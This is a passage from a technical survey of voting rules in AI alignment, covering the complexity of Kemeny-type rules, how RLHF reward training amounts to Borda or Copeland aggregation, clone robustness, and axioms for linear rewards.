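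The times assume a fixed way of breaking ties, such as alphabetical order, and ties are common when there are few voters. With five annotators who each give a strict ranking, every majority has a margin of 1, 3 or 5. Four responses produce six pairwise majorities, so some margins must be equal, and the ranked-pairs winner can depend on which of these the computer takes first. A developer who doesn't want an arbitrary order to determine the winner might ask for every alternative that wins under *some* way of breaking the ties. Markus Brill and Felix Fischer proved in 2012 that finding these alternatives is NP-hard for ranked pairs. It is also NP-hard for instant runoff, though de Panafieu, Durand and Lang (2026), in *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting*, describe that problem as manageable in practice.

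### Rules that look for the smallest change

*Kemeny's rule*, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, picks the ranking that disagrees least with the voters. For each possible ranking, it counts the pairs of candidates that each voter orders the other way, then adds up the counts.

In the earlier example, three of the five annotators rank A, B, B′ and two rank B, B′, A. The order A, B, B′ matches the first three. The other two disagree with it about A and B and about A and B′, which makes 4 disagreements. The order B, A, B′ has 5, because three annotators disagree with it about A and B and two about A and B′. B, B′, A has 6, and the three orders that put B′ above B have at least 9. Kemeny therefore returns A, B, B′, as Copeland does.

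*Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) gives a shorter way to calculate this sum. Any ranking must disagree with at least the minority on each pair, which here means two annotators on A and B, two on A and B′, and none on B and B′, so the sum is at least 4. Going against a majority adds that majority's margin, so putting B above A adds 1. If the majorities contain no cycle, the best ranking follows them all. Otherwise, the best ranking overrules enough majorities to break every cycle, with the smallest possible total margin.

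Three other rules also look for the smallest change that would produce a clear winner.

- *Dodgson's rule* counts how many swaps of neighbouring alternatives on the ballots would make an alternative the Condorcet winner. (Charles Dodgson is better known as Lewis Carroll.)
- *Young's rule* counts how many voters would have to be absent.
- *Slater's rule* counts how many majorities the ranking overrules and ignores their margins.

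In the 23-voter profile, the lowest totals that put each alternative first are these.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny (disagreements) | 36 | 30 | 32 |
| Dodgson (swaps) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Young (absent voters) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Slater (majorities overruled) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B wins under the first three rules. Slater's rule leaves a three-way tie, because overruling any one of the three majorities breaks the cycle.

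### What makes these rules hard

The obvious way to run Kemeny's rule is to try every possible order of the responses. A computer that checks a billion orders a second needs about four milliseconds for ten responses, 22 minutes for fifteen, and 77 years for twenty.

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved that finding the winner is NP-hard under both Kemeny's and Dodgson's rules, so no method can avoid this kind of growth altogether unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe later gave a more exact result in *Exact Analysis of Dodgson Elections*. They proved that finding a Dodgson winner is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ, meaning that the problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. *Exact Complexity of the Winner Problem for Young Elections* gives the same result for Young's rule, and Hemaspaandra,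 Spakowski and Vogel proved it for Kemeny's. Lampis (2021) proved it for Slater's in *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP*.

Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could also send one batch of questions to a machine that answers any NP question instantly. Allowing a small number of questions one after another, instead of a batch, gives the same class. Suppose five annotators rank ten responses and a developer wants to know whether A is a Kemeny winner. There are 45 pairs of responses, so a ranking can have at most 225 disagreements with the annotators. The question "is there a ranking with at most k disagreements?" is in NP, and eight such questions are enough to find the minimum, because each answer halves the remaining range. A ninth question determines whether some ranking with A first achieves that minimum.

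For a developer with a good solver, answering nine questions is not much harder than answering one. The exact complexity class matters more to anyone who wants to check the result. An annotator can prove that a published ranking is not the best by showing a better one, but there may be no comparable shortcut for proving that it is the best. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) shows that checking whether a ranking is the best is complete for coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a quickly checkable proof. Anyone can check a Borda result by adding up the points again.

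Kemeny's rule is easy to compute with two voters, because either voter's ranking is a best ranking. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard with four, and left three as an open question. In 2026, Peters and Madarasi each proved independently that it is also NP-hard with three. Peters credits the key construction to an OpenAI model, GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which found it in about four hours. He then simplified it with the help of AI systems and had the proof checked by computer.

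The proof turns a known hard problem, Max Cut, into an election. The task in Max Cut is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For each point, Peters creates six large blocks of alternatives whose majorities form cycles. The blocks can be ordered in two equally good ways, one for each group. For each link, Peters adds two more alternatives, which add fewer disagreements if the link's ends are in different groups. The Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest disagreements, therefore gives the best division of the network.

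These elections are very different from a set of chatbot answers, since a network of ten points would need almost 900 million alternatives. The theorem describes how computing time grows in the worst case, and it doesn't show that any particular set of 50 responses is difficult.

### When the hard rules become easy

The computational hardness comes from cycles in the majority preferences. *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) separates the majority margins into a cyclic part and the rest, and shows that Kemeny's rule is easy to compute when the cyclic part is zero.

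One way to guarantee this is to collect simpler judgments. Suppose each annotator gives every response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The margin between two responses is then the difference in their numbers of thumbs up, so the majorities cannot form a cycle, and sorting by approvals gives the Kemeny ranking. *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (2018) proves that Slater's rule is also easy to compute for two-way judgments like these. *Cycles and Intractability* shows that adding a third grade, such as "acceptable", can produce essentially the same patterns of majorities as full rankings, which makes Kemeny's rule as hard to compute as it is for full rankings.

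The majorities also form a ranking, with no cycles, if more than two thirds of the voters agree on every pair, because a cycle of three would need at least one voter whose own preferences were circular. Madarasi proves that for any fixed number of voters from three up, Kemeny's rule is hard to compute if the guaranteed level of agreement is two thirds or less, so the threshold is exact. To exceed it, five annotators would have to split at least 4 to 1 on every pair of responses, which is a demanding requirement.

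Changing a rule slightly can also make it easier to compute. Peter Fishburn proposed a version of Dodgson's rule that gives the same result if every voter is copied the same number of times. A computer can run this version in polynomial time by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem also used to find maximal lotteries.

### Exact solvers

Even without special conditions, a program doesn't have to try every order. Once the top ten of twenty responses are chosen, their best order doesn't depend on how the other ten are arranged, so the program can build the best ranking from the best rankings of smaller sets. Twenty responses have only about a million such sets, but each extra response doubles the number, so forty responses have about a trillion.

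Larger cases need an integer program, in which a solver decides which alternative in each pair ranks higher and a constraint on each set of three rules out cycles. Phung and Hamel (2025) report in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem* that this method alone becomes slow and unpredictable from about 100 alternatives. They first look for pairs whose order they can prove. If x beats y by a wide enough margin, no optimal ranking puts y above x, however the alternatives between them are arranged. They also look for groups in which every member beats every member of the next group, because a solver can rank these groups separately and join the results.

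On a laptop, this approach solved all but four of more than 5,000 sets of real rankings within 300 seconds of solver time each. Some of the sets had as many as a thousand alternatives.

Running time depends more on how much the voters agree than on the number of alternatives. Phung and Hamel generated rankings of 500 alternatives by ten voters who each had a fixed chance of ordering a pair correctly. When that chance was 57%, the largest group left to solve after the preparation had about 12 alternatives on average. At 51%, it had about 498, because the preparation still settled the order of about 95% of the pairs but could no longer split the alternatives into smaller groups. Chatbots may run into this problem, since a model often gives nearly the same answer several times and people's preferences between paraphrases may be close to random. Removing near-duplicates before the vote would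 help more than a faster solver.

### Approximations

A developer can also accept a ranking with more disagreements than the minimum. The guaranteed limit is usually a multiple of that minimum, so a 2-approximation has at most twice as many disagreements as the best ranking.

One 2-approximation replaces Kemeny's count with the *footrule*, which adds up how many places each alternative has to move to get from one ranking to another. The footrule distance between two rankings is at least the number of pairs they disagree on, and at most twice that number. The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance therefore has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. A computer can find this ranking in polynomial time because doing so only requires matching alternatives to positions.

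A factor of two is a weak guarantee, though, because copying the single ballot that disagrees least with the others also achieves it. Two ballots can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the best ranking, and averaging this bound over all the ballots gives the factor of two.

Sorting by simpler scores has looser guarantees. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) gives an approximation factor of 5 for sorting by Borda score and 4 for sorting by Copeland score. It also reports that Copeland's rankings tend to be better in experiments. Of the approximations the paper compares, only Copeland is guaranteed to put a Condorcet winner first.

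The *pivot algorithm* of Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman picks an alternative at random, puts everything that beats it above it and everything it beats below it, and repeats this within each part. On average, the resulting ranking has at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. If there is no cycle, the algorithm always finds the Kemeny ranking. In the 23-voter profile, the winner depends on which alternative it randomly picks first. Picking B gives the ranking A, B, C; picking C gives B, C, A; and picking A gives C, A, B.

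Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found an *approximation scheme* that, for any fixed ε above zero, finds a ranking with at most 1 + ε times the minimum number of disagreements in polynomial time. The running time has to rise steeply as ε shrinks, because disagreements come in whole numbers, so a small enough ε guarantees an exact minimum. For the five annotators, whose minimum is 4, any ε below 0.25 guarantees a ranking with exactly 4 disagreements.

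None of these approximation factors guarantees the same winner as Kemeny's rule. For the five annotators, Borda's order (B, A, B′) has 5 disagreements and the minimum is 4, so it is only 25% worse by Kemeny's measure, but it puts a different answer first. An approximation with a small factor may be good enough for training on whole rankings, but if the system returns only the top response, the factor gives little assurance that this response is Kemeny's winner.

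### What voters have to supply

Running a voting rule takes communication as well as computing time. De Panafieu and colleagues argue that communication matters more in practice, because machines do the computing but people have to supply the preferences. The *communication complexity* of a rule is the number of bits that voters must send in the worst case, using the method of questioning that minimizes this number.

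| Rule | Bits, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Plurality | n·log m |
| Instant runoff | n·(log m)² |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | n·m·log m |

With 1,000 responses, a voter needs about 10 bits to name a favourite, as in plurality voting, and about 8,500 to give a full ranking. Instant runoff is much closer to plurality because most voters never have to give a full ranking. The system first asks everyone for their favourite. In each round, it removes the response with the fewest supporters and asks only those supporters for their next choice. When k responses remain, at most 1/k of the voters support the least popular one, so over all rounds each voter names at most about seven responses on average. The version of instant runoff that elects a committee needs the same order of communication.

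When the alternatives are essays, comparisons measure an annotator's effort better than bits do. Naming a favourite out of 1,000 essays takes only 10 bits, but the annotator has to read all 1,000 first. Finding a favourite among ten essays takes nine comparisons. Ranking all ten takes at least 22 in the worst case, because 21 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million of the 3.6 million possible orders.

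A group can also make fewer comparisons if it only wants to find a Condorcet winner. With ten responses, it can hold a knockout of nine majority votes, then compare the survivor with the responses it hasn't yet faced, which takes at most eight more votes. Computing every response's Copeland score takes all 45 comparisons.

Developers usually collect judgments in batches, so it also matters how much information a rule needs from each batch to combine it with later ones. Theorists call this amount the rule's *compilation complexity*. For ten responses, plurality and Borda need ten totals each. Copeland, Schulze, ranked pairs, Kemeny and Slater need only 45 majority counts, one for each pair of responses, which can be added across batches without loss. Different annotators can judge different pairs, provided each pair gets a fair sample of people. Instant runoff needs more information, because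 the next batch may change the order of elimination. The developer has to keep either the ballots or up to 5,120 totals that record how many voters would favour each response in every possible set of remaining responses.

The last cost is the number of voters. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) calculates how many randomly chosen voters are enough to find the winner of a larger election. Suppose that changing the winner would require at least a share ε of all voters to change their ballots. For Borda, the sample finds the right winner with probability at least 1 − δ if it contains

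(9 / 2ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

voters. With ε at 10% and δ at 5%, that is about 2,700 voters for ten responses and 4,800 for a thousand. The size of the whole population doesn't matter, and a hundred times as many responses needs less than twice as many voters. For plurality, *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) finds that even the number of alternatives makes no difference.

For close elections, the formula gives much larger numbers: if ε falls to 1%, it gives a hundred times as many voters. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, though a jury of five is far below them whichever rule it uses.

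### Elections among model responses

A language model can produce more responses than any computer could list, so even plurality can't run on all of them. One solution is to hold the election among a short list of responses generated by the model. With 20 responses, exact Kemeny and all the fast rules run well within reasonable time. In Conitzer and colleagues' design with 100 simulated voters, predicting all 2,000 ratings, one per voter for each response, would take far more computing than counting the votes.

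With hundreds of responses, Kemeny may finish in a second or run for many minutes, depending on how much the voters agree, and a user waiting for a reply can't tell which. Schulze and ranked pairs are safer because their running time is predictable, and like Kemeny they elect a Condorcet winner and can resolve cycles. Dodgson and Young have little to recommend them here, since they are as hard as Kemeny in theory and need each voter's complete ballot.

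Training a reward model takes more than ranking a short list, because the model has to score responses that nobody has compared. Borda adapts best to this. A response's Borda score, divided by the maximum possible score, is the chance that a random voter prefers it to a random other response. About 740 random comparisons are enough to estimate that chance to within five percentage points, with 95% probability, regardless of how many other responses there are.

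Copeland is harder to extend because it needs the majority's preference on each pair, not just one person's. If 60% of a population prefers x to y, a random jury of five will mostly prefer y about 32% of the time. Schulze, ranked pairs and Kemeny are even harder to extend, because the order of x and y can depend on majority preferences among responses that neither has been compared with.

Borda's advantage requires a definition of a "random other response". In training, that definition usually depends on the model that generates the responses, and the B′ example showed that changing it can change the winner.

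## Which voting rule does ordinary training from human feedback already apply?

Developers who train on human comparisons already use something close to the Borda rule, mostly without having chosen it. A Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses in Borda order if annotators compare every pair equally often and training can assign any score to each response. Real training meets neither condition exactly, but the result shows how the method handles disagreement in the simplest case.

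### Why the scores follow Borda

Let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and let σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the curve that turns a lead in score into a probability of winning. Training looks for the scores r with the smallest *loss*, a number that is larger the less probable the scores make the recorded choices:

L(r) = −Σ p(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y))

The sum covers every ordered pair, so x and y appear once for the people who chose x and once for those who chose y. At the minimum, a small change in any one score makes no difference to the loss, so its derivative is zero. Writing s for σ(r(x) − r(y)), the two terms for x and y contribute −p(x, y)·(1 − s) + p(y, x)·s to the derivative for r(x). The two shares add up to 1, so this simplifies to s − p(x, y). Adding up over all the other responses and setting the total to zero gives

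Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y)

The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, because each annotator gives x a point for every response ranked below it. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of the same quantity. Training therefore makes each response's predicted *total* wins match its actual total, though the model may get individual pairs wrong.

We finish the proof by adding ½ to both sides, as if x had also tied with itself. The left-hand side is then f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including x. The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher r.

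Some data have no best-fitting scores. If all five annotators in the running example had ranked B′ last, lowering its score would always improve the fit. Developers prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2)·Σ r(x)², to the loss. The penalty adds λ·r(x) to the left-hand side of the equation. That side still rises with r(x), so the ranking is still Borda's.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Both papers assumed that preferences follow the model. If they do, majority preferences never form a cycle, and the Borda and Copeland rules agree. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

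### Fitting the five annotators

Three of the five annotators rank A, B, B′ and two rank B, B′, A. The Borda scores of A, B and B′ are 6, 7 and 2, or 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 per annotator. Only differences between the fitted scores matter, so B′ can be set to 0. The best fit then gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55.

| | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats B′ | 60% | 78% |
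| B beats B′ | 100% | 82% |

The model gets each response's total right. For A, the predicted win rates of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do the actual rates of 60% and 60%. But the model gets every pair wrong, and it predicts the wrong winner for A against B. It gives B a high score to fit B's perfect record against B′, and that score also lowers A's predicted win rate against B.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same profile, with colours instead of answers, and treats the Borda winner as a counterintuitive result that a better method should avoid.

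Replacing σ with a different curve wouldn't solve this. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) studied a large class of models that explain choices by a score plus random noise. They proved that fitting such a model satisfies a version of Pareto optimality and a form of monotonicity (extra support for a response can't hurt it), but does not always follow the majority. Their results assume that each response has its own score, and Pareto optimality can fail when responses share parameters, as they do in a real reward model.

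The ranking also depends on which pairs annotators see and how often each candidate appears. If nobody had compared A with B′, the fit would put A ahead of B by 0.41, the same as if B′ didn't exist. For these five annotators, B ranks above A only if B′ makes up more than a fifth of the candidates.

### From scores to a policy

The last step of RLHF multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(β·r). If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability, the fitted scores lead to these policies.

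| β | A | B | B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | under 1% |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | under 1% |

Without B′, β at 10 gave A about 98% of the time. Adding one paraphrase that nobody ranks first has almost reversed the policy.

Answers with higher Borda scores gain more probability relative to where they started, but the answer with the highest score may not become the most common. Suppose the starting model gives A 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. With the same scores and β at 1, training raises A to 83% and B to 14%. B's relative gain is much larger, but A is still the most common answer.

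### When the majority's verdict replaces the votes

Many developers collect several judgments on a pair, keep only the majority's verdict and discard the split as noise. Every share p(x, y) then becomes 1 or 0, so the right-hand side of the equation counts the majority contests that x wins, which is x's Copeland score. Halpern and colleagues point out that this small step in preparing the data changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland.

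With the five annotators, the totals become 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for B′, so A comes first. In the earlier profile of 23 voters, where Borda elects C, each alternative wins one contest, so all three tie.

This also resolves an apparent disagreement in the literature. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to computing Copeland winners, but its example uses only preferences that are unanimous or evenly split. Replacing each of these preferences with the majority's verdict changes nothing, so the two rules produce the same ranking.

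Majority labels omit the margin of each vote, so a 3–2 split gets the same label as a 5–0 one. If the majorities contain no cycle, the data also don't limit the gaps between scores. Those gaps depend on λ and on how long training runs, so the policy may favour A just as strongly after a narrow vote as after a unanimous one.

Developers more commonly collect a single judgment on each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed that RLHF then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and elects Condorcet winners. The reason is the same, since a single judgment is always 1 or 0. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person. Suppose the developer picks one of the five annotators at random for each of the three pairs, with repeats allowed. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons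 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, the three labels form a cycle and the answers tie. B is therefore more likely than A to come first, even though A is the Condorcet winner among the annotators.

A reward model may also pool single judgments from many similar prompts. It then learns something closer to the real share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and its ranking moves back towards the Borda order.

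### Clones

In classical voting theory, alternatives are clones if no voter ranks anything else between them, as with B and B′. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that adding a clone should never change the result, except perhaps for which clone wins. Borda violates this condition, since adding B′ changes its winner from A to B.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted the condition to reward learning. They describe each response by a list of numbers, so that similar responses are close together. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if for every tolerance δ, however small, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has only two effects:

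- The new response and its near-copy get scores within δ of each other.
- No existing response's score changes by more than δ.

This is stricter than the classical condition in one respect, because it protects all the scores, not just the winner. It applies only when the data match the population's true shares, since extra comparisons are useful when the data are noisy.

Standard training fails this test even when the copies are exact. In the counterexample, 40% of annotators tend to rank three answers x, y, z; 30% tend to rank them z, x, y; and 30% tend to rank them y, z, x, all with slight noise in their choices. The table shows how often each answer beats the others, counting a comparison with itself or its copy as 50%.

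| | Against x | Against y | Against z | Total | Total with a copy of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

At first x has the highest total. Adding a copy of z means that z's column is counted twice, and y does much better against z than x does, so y overtakes x.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but language models mostly produce near-copies. Merging everything within a fixed distance doesn't meet the definition, because a response just outside that distance still counts in full. The solution Procaccia and colleagues propose is to give each response a weight w. Imagine picking a point at random from the space of all possible responses and assigning it to the nearest response in the data. The weight w(x) is the chance that this is x. Responses in crowded regions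 have small weights, and the training loss becomes

−Σ w(x)·w(y)·p(x, y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2)·Σ w(x)·r(x)²

The method ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which beating y is worth w(y) points. If z and its copy split z's old weight, the totals don't change and x stays first. When responses are spread evenly, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to standard training. The weighted method can be seen as approximating standard training on every possible response, using the nearest known response in place of each unknown one.

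Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's opinion changes only gradually between similar responses. They also assume enough comparisons of every pair to know what share of the population prefers each response.

The experiment used a single question, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focusing on food, art or romance. It also played three types of annotator, with the same cyclic preferences as in the counterexample. A second dataset added descriptions focusing on restaurants, which are similar to the food ones. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Under standard training, the topic with the highest average score was romance in the first dataset and art in the second. Under the weighted loss, the average scores hardly changed between the two datasets.

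The experiment confirms that the problem can arise with real text and a neural network, where each response appears in only one comparison. It cannot show how often the problem arises, because it used preferences designed to produce it and involved no human participants. Procaccia and colleagues note that ordinary answers to a question like this may not fall into such distinct categories.

The guarantee doesn't cover the five annotators, because it assumes that the choice between two nearly identical answers is close to a coin toss, and all five choose B over B′. With weights, A still comes first only if B′ has less than a fifth of the total. For example, if the space of responses is a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0, B at 0.9 and B′ at 1, then B′ gets a weight of 5% and A wins. If B and B′ swap places, B′ gets 50% and B wins.

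The method therefore depends on the developer's choice of similarity measure and space of possible responses. In the Paris experiment, the positions came from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and the results were similar for several choices of space. But an embedding may place two answers close together when they differ by a single "not", and annotators would probably not be indifferent between those. Treating B and B′ as one answer would make A win again, but someone has to decide that they are the same.

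### When annotators judge by different criteria

Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The theorem applies to all of these, with each hidden criterion treated as a voter.

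The first test used artificial data in which each alternative was a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's value was the number itself. From 0.8 up, its value was either double the number or zero, with equal probability, so its average value was still the number itself. An alternative just below 0.8 beat a random opponent about 90% of the time, but one just above 0.8 did so only about 45% of the time. The fitted scores closely followed these win rates, which are the Borda scores, rather than the average values.

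The larger experiment used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The criterion could be guessed from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as they had.

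They trained reward models on these labels and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each prompt came with one safe response and one harmful one.

| Labels used in training | Harmful response scores higher | Agreement with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

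On a jailbreak prompt, the two criteria usually split their votes between a harmful answer and a refusal. Borda then ranks these two responses by how they compare with all the others, so a harmful answer can beat a refusal if it is very helpful. The figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since any method that merges two criteria into one score has to trade them off.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest learning a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range is a sign that the criteria conflict. A developer can then rank responses by the low end of the range, so that a response that does very badly on one criterion ranks low even if it does well on the other. In the better of their two versions, this cut the share of harmful responses that scored higher to 13.4%, while agreement on helpfulness fell only to 66.2%. Ranking by the average of the range instead gave 32.1%,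 which is worse than standard training, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking.

### Is Borda a good rule to have?

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring breadth of support. A response ranks high if most people find it acceptable compared with most of the alternatives, and a divisive response tends to rank lower. This property is attractive for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers.

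Borda also suits the data that developers have, which is the share of annotators who prefer each response to each other one. Plurality can't be computed from these shares. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers x, y, z and another ranks them z, y, x. Every pair splits one to one, as it also would if the rankings were y, x, z and z, x, y. But plurality ties x with z in the first case and y with z in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, only Borda and rules equivalent to it can be computed from these shares. Copeland can be too, but it doesn't give points by position.

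The usual complaint is that rewarding broad acceptability favours bland answers. Suppose 20 annotators rank four answers to someone who asks whether to rent or buy a home: "buy", "rent", "it depends" and a muddled version of "it depends". Eleven put "buy" first and "rent" last, nine do the opposite, and everyone puts "it depends" second and the muddled version third. Under the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer ranked below it, "it depends" beats "buy" by 40 points to 33, although a majority ranks "buy" first. Without the muddled version, "buy" wins by 22 to 20.

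*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, besides any deliberate safety training, why chatbots often seem to give "the safe average" of people's views. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same model on the same comparisons under different voting rules.

An answer can also lose under Borda even if it has both a majority and the highest average value. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value x at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value y at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values z at 2. The average value of x is 6, compared with 2.8 for y, and 60% of people prefer x to each of the others. But Borda ranks y first because y beats z by 90 to 10, while x beats z by only 60 to 40.

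## Can a reward model respect unanimous and majority preferences?

Bradley–Terry training respects unanimous preferences as long as the model can give each response any score. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so raising one response's score also changes others, and the trained model can contradict a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the simplest kind of reward model and proposes a voting rule that avoids the problem.

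### Rankings a linear reward can't produce

Their model is linear social choice. As in Dai and Fleisig's setting, each response is a vector x of d numerical features, and each voter judges it by a weighted sum of those features, using weights the developer doesn't know. The reward model is also a list of d weights, θ, and scores each response as θ·x. The aggregation rule has to return a ranking that some θ produces.

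A linear reward ranks responses by how far they lie along the direction of θ. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses an example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. As with the reward model that scored answers only by length, a linear reward can rank these responses in only two of the six possible orders, and neither puts the middle response first.

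Two features allow more rankings than one, but still few. As the reward model's weight vector turns through a full circle, each pair of responses swaps places twice, so ten responses have at most 90 available rankings out of about 3.6 million. Every ranking is available only when the number of features is at least one less than the number of responses, and no three responses lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on.

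A linear reward may be unable to produce the majority's ranking even if it can produce each voter's. Suppose three answers P, Q and R are at the corners of a triangle in feature space, with a compromise M at its centre. Three voters rank them P, M, Q, R; Q, M, P, R; and R, M, P, Q. M beats every corner by 2 to 1, and the majority ranking is M, P, Q, R. But M's score is the average of the corners' scores, so no linear reward puts M first. Ge and colleagues give a similar example with seven responses, and they require pairwise majority consistency only when some linear reward can produce the majority's ranking.

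### How fitting reverses a unanimous preference

Training picks the θ with the smallest total loss,

L(θ) = Σ n(x, y) · ℓ(θ·y − θ·x)

where n(x, y) is the number of voters who prefer x to y. The function ℓ sets the penalty for scoring y above x, and Bradley–Terry uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + exp(t)). Developers like *convex* functions, whose slope never falls, because they are easy to minimise. Ge and colleagues proved that a very broad class of them fails. It contains every ℓ that drops below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. For each such ℓ, there are responses and voters for which training violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

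Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) give an example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with a single voter and a reward model whose weight vector θ must have length 1. The voter's weights are (0.5, 1), and the responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter values these at 0.5, 0 and 0.05, which ranks them a, c, b. The best-fitting θ is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives c a score of about −0.09 and ranks it below b, contrary to the voter's preference.

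| Bradley–Terry loss on | With the voter's own direction | With the fitted direction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| a over c | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| c over b | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Total | 1.68 | 1.34 |

The voter's own direction gets every comparison right but still has the higher loss. Turning the arrow towards a makes the model much more confident about the two comparisons that involve a, because a is far from b and c. It also puts b and c in the wrong order, but this adds little to the loss because they are close together.

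Without the length limit, a longer θ in the voter's direction would push all three losses towards zero, and the problem would disappear. Disagreement among voters creates a similar limit, even if no one sets one. If two annotators prefer x to y and a third prefers y to x, widening the gap between the scores reduces the loss on two records but raises it on the third, and beyond some point the total loss rises. When the disputed pairs point in enough different directions, θ can't grow long in any of them.

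Ge and colleagues' construction uses three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. Let the copies be a′ = (1.9, 1), b′ = (0.9, 1) and c′ = (−0.1, 0.05). Two annotators rank the six a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and a third ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All three agree only that c′ is better than c. Bradley–Terry training gives a θ of about (0.42, 0.09), which scores c′ at −0.04, below c's score of 0.

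This happens because the disputed comparisons fit best when the scores of a, b and c are evenly spaced. The three responses are already evenly spaced on the first feature, so θ puts most of its weight there, and c′ is slightly lower than c on that feature.

The result also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three annotators share a full ranking and the weights (1, 4) would produce it. The published proof has a minor error here. It places c′ at (−ε, δε) for small ε and δ and gives (1, 1) as weights that produce the majority's ranking, but those weights put c′ below c. The weights (1, 2/δ) produce the majority's ranking, so the theorem still holds.

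### Why majority verdicts aren't enough

In the linear model, replacing each split vote with the majority's choice restores pairwise majority consistency. If some θ agrees with every majority, scaling it up drives the total loss towards its minimum. Any other ranking disagrees with the majority on at least one pair, which keeps its loss from getting close to that minimum.

Pareto optimality still fails, and a different loss won't help, because Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee it. Their proof uses nine responses, but five are enough. In the smaller example, P, Q, R and S are at the corners of a triangular pyramid and M is at its centre. As in the triangle, M can't come first. Suppose the majority verdicts are that M beats every corner, P beats Q and R, Q beats R and S, R beats S, and S beats P.

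The rule must rank at least one corner above M. Each row of the table lists five voters whose rankings produce exactly these verdicts. Every voter ranks the first corner listed at the top, M second, and the other corners below M in the order shown.

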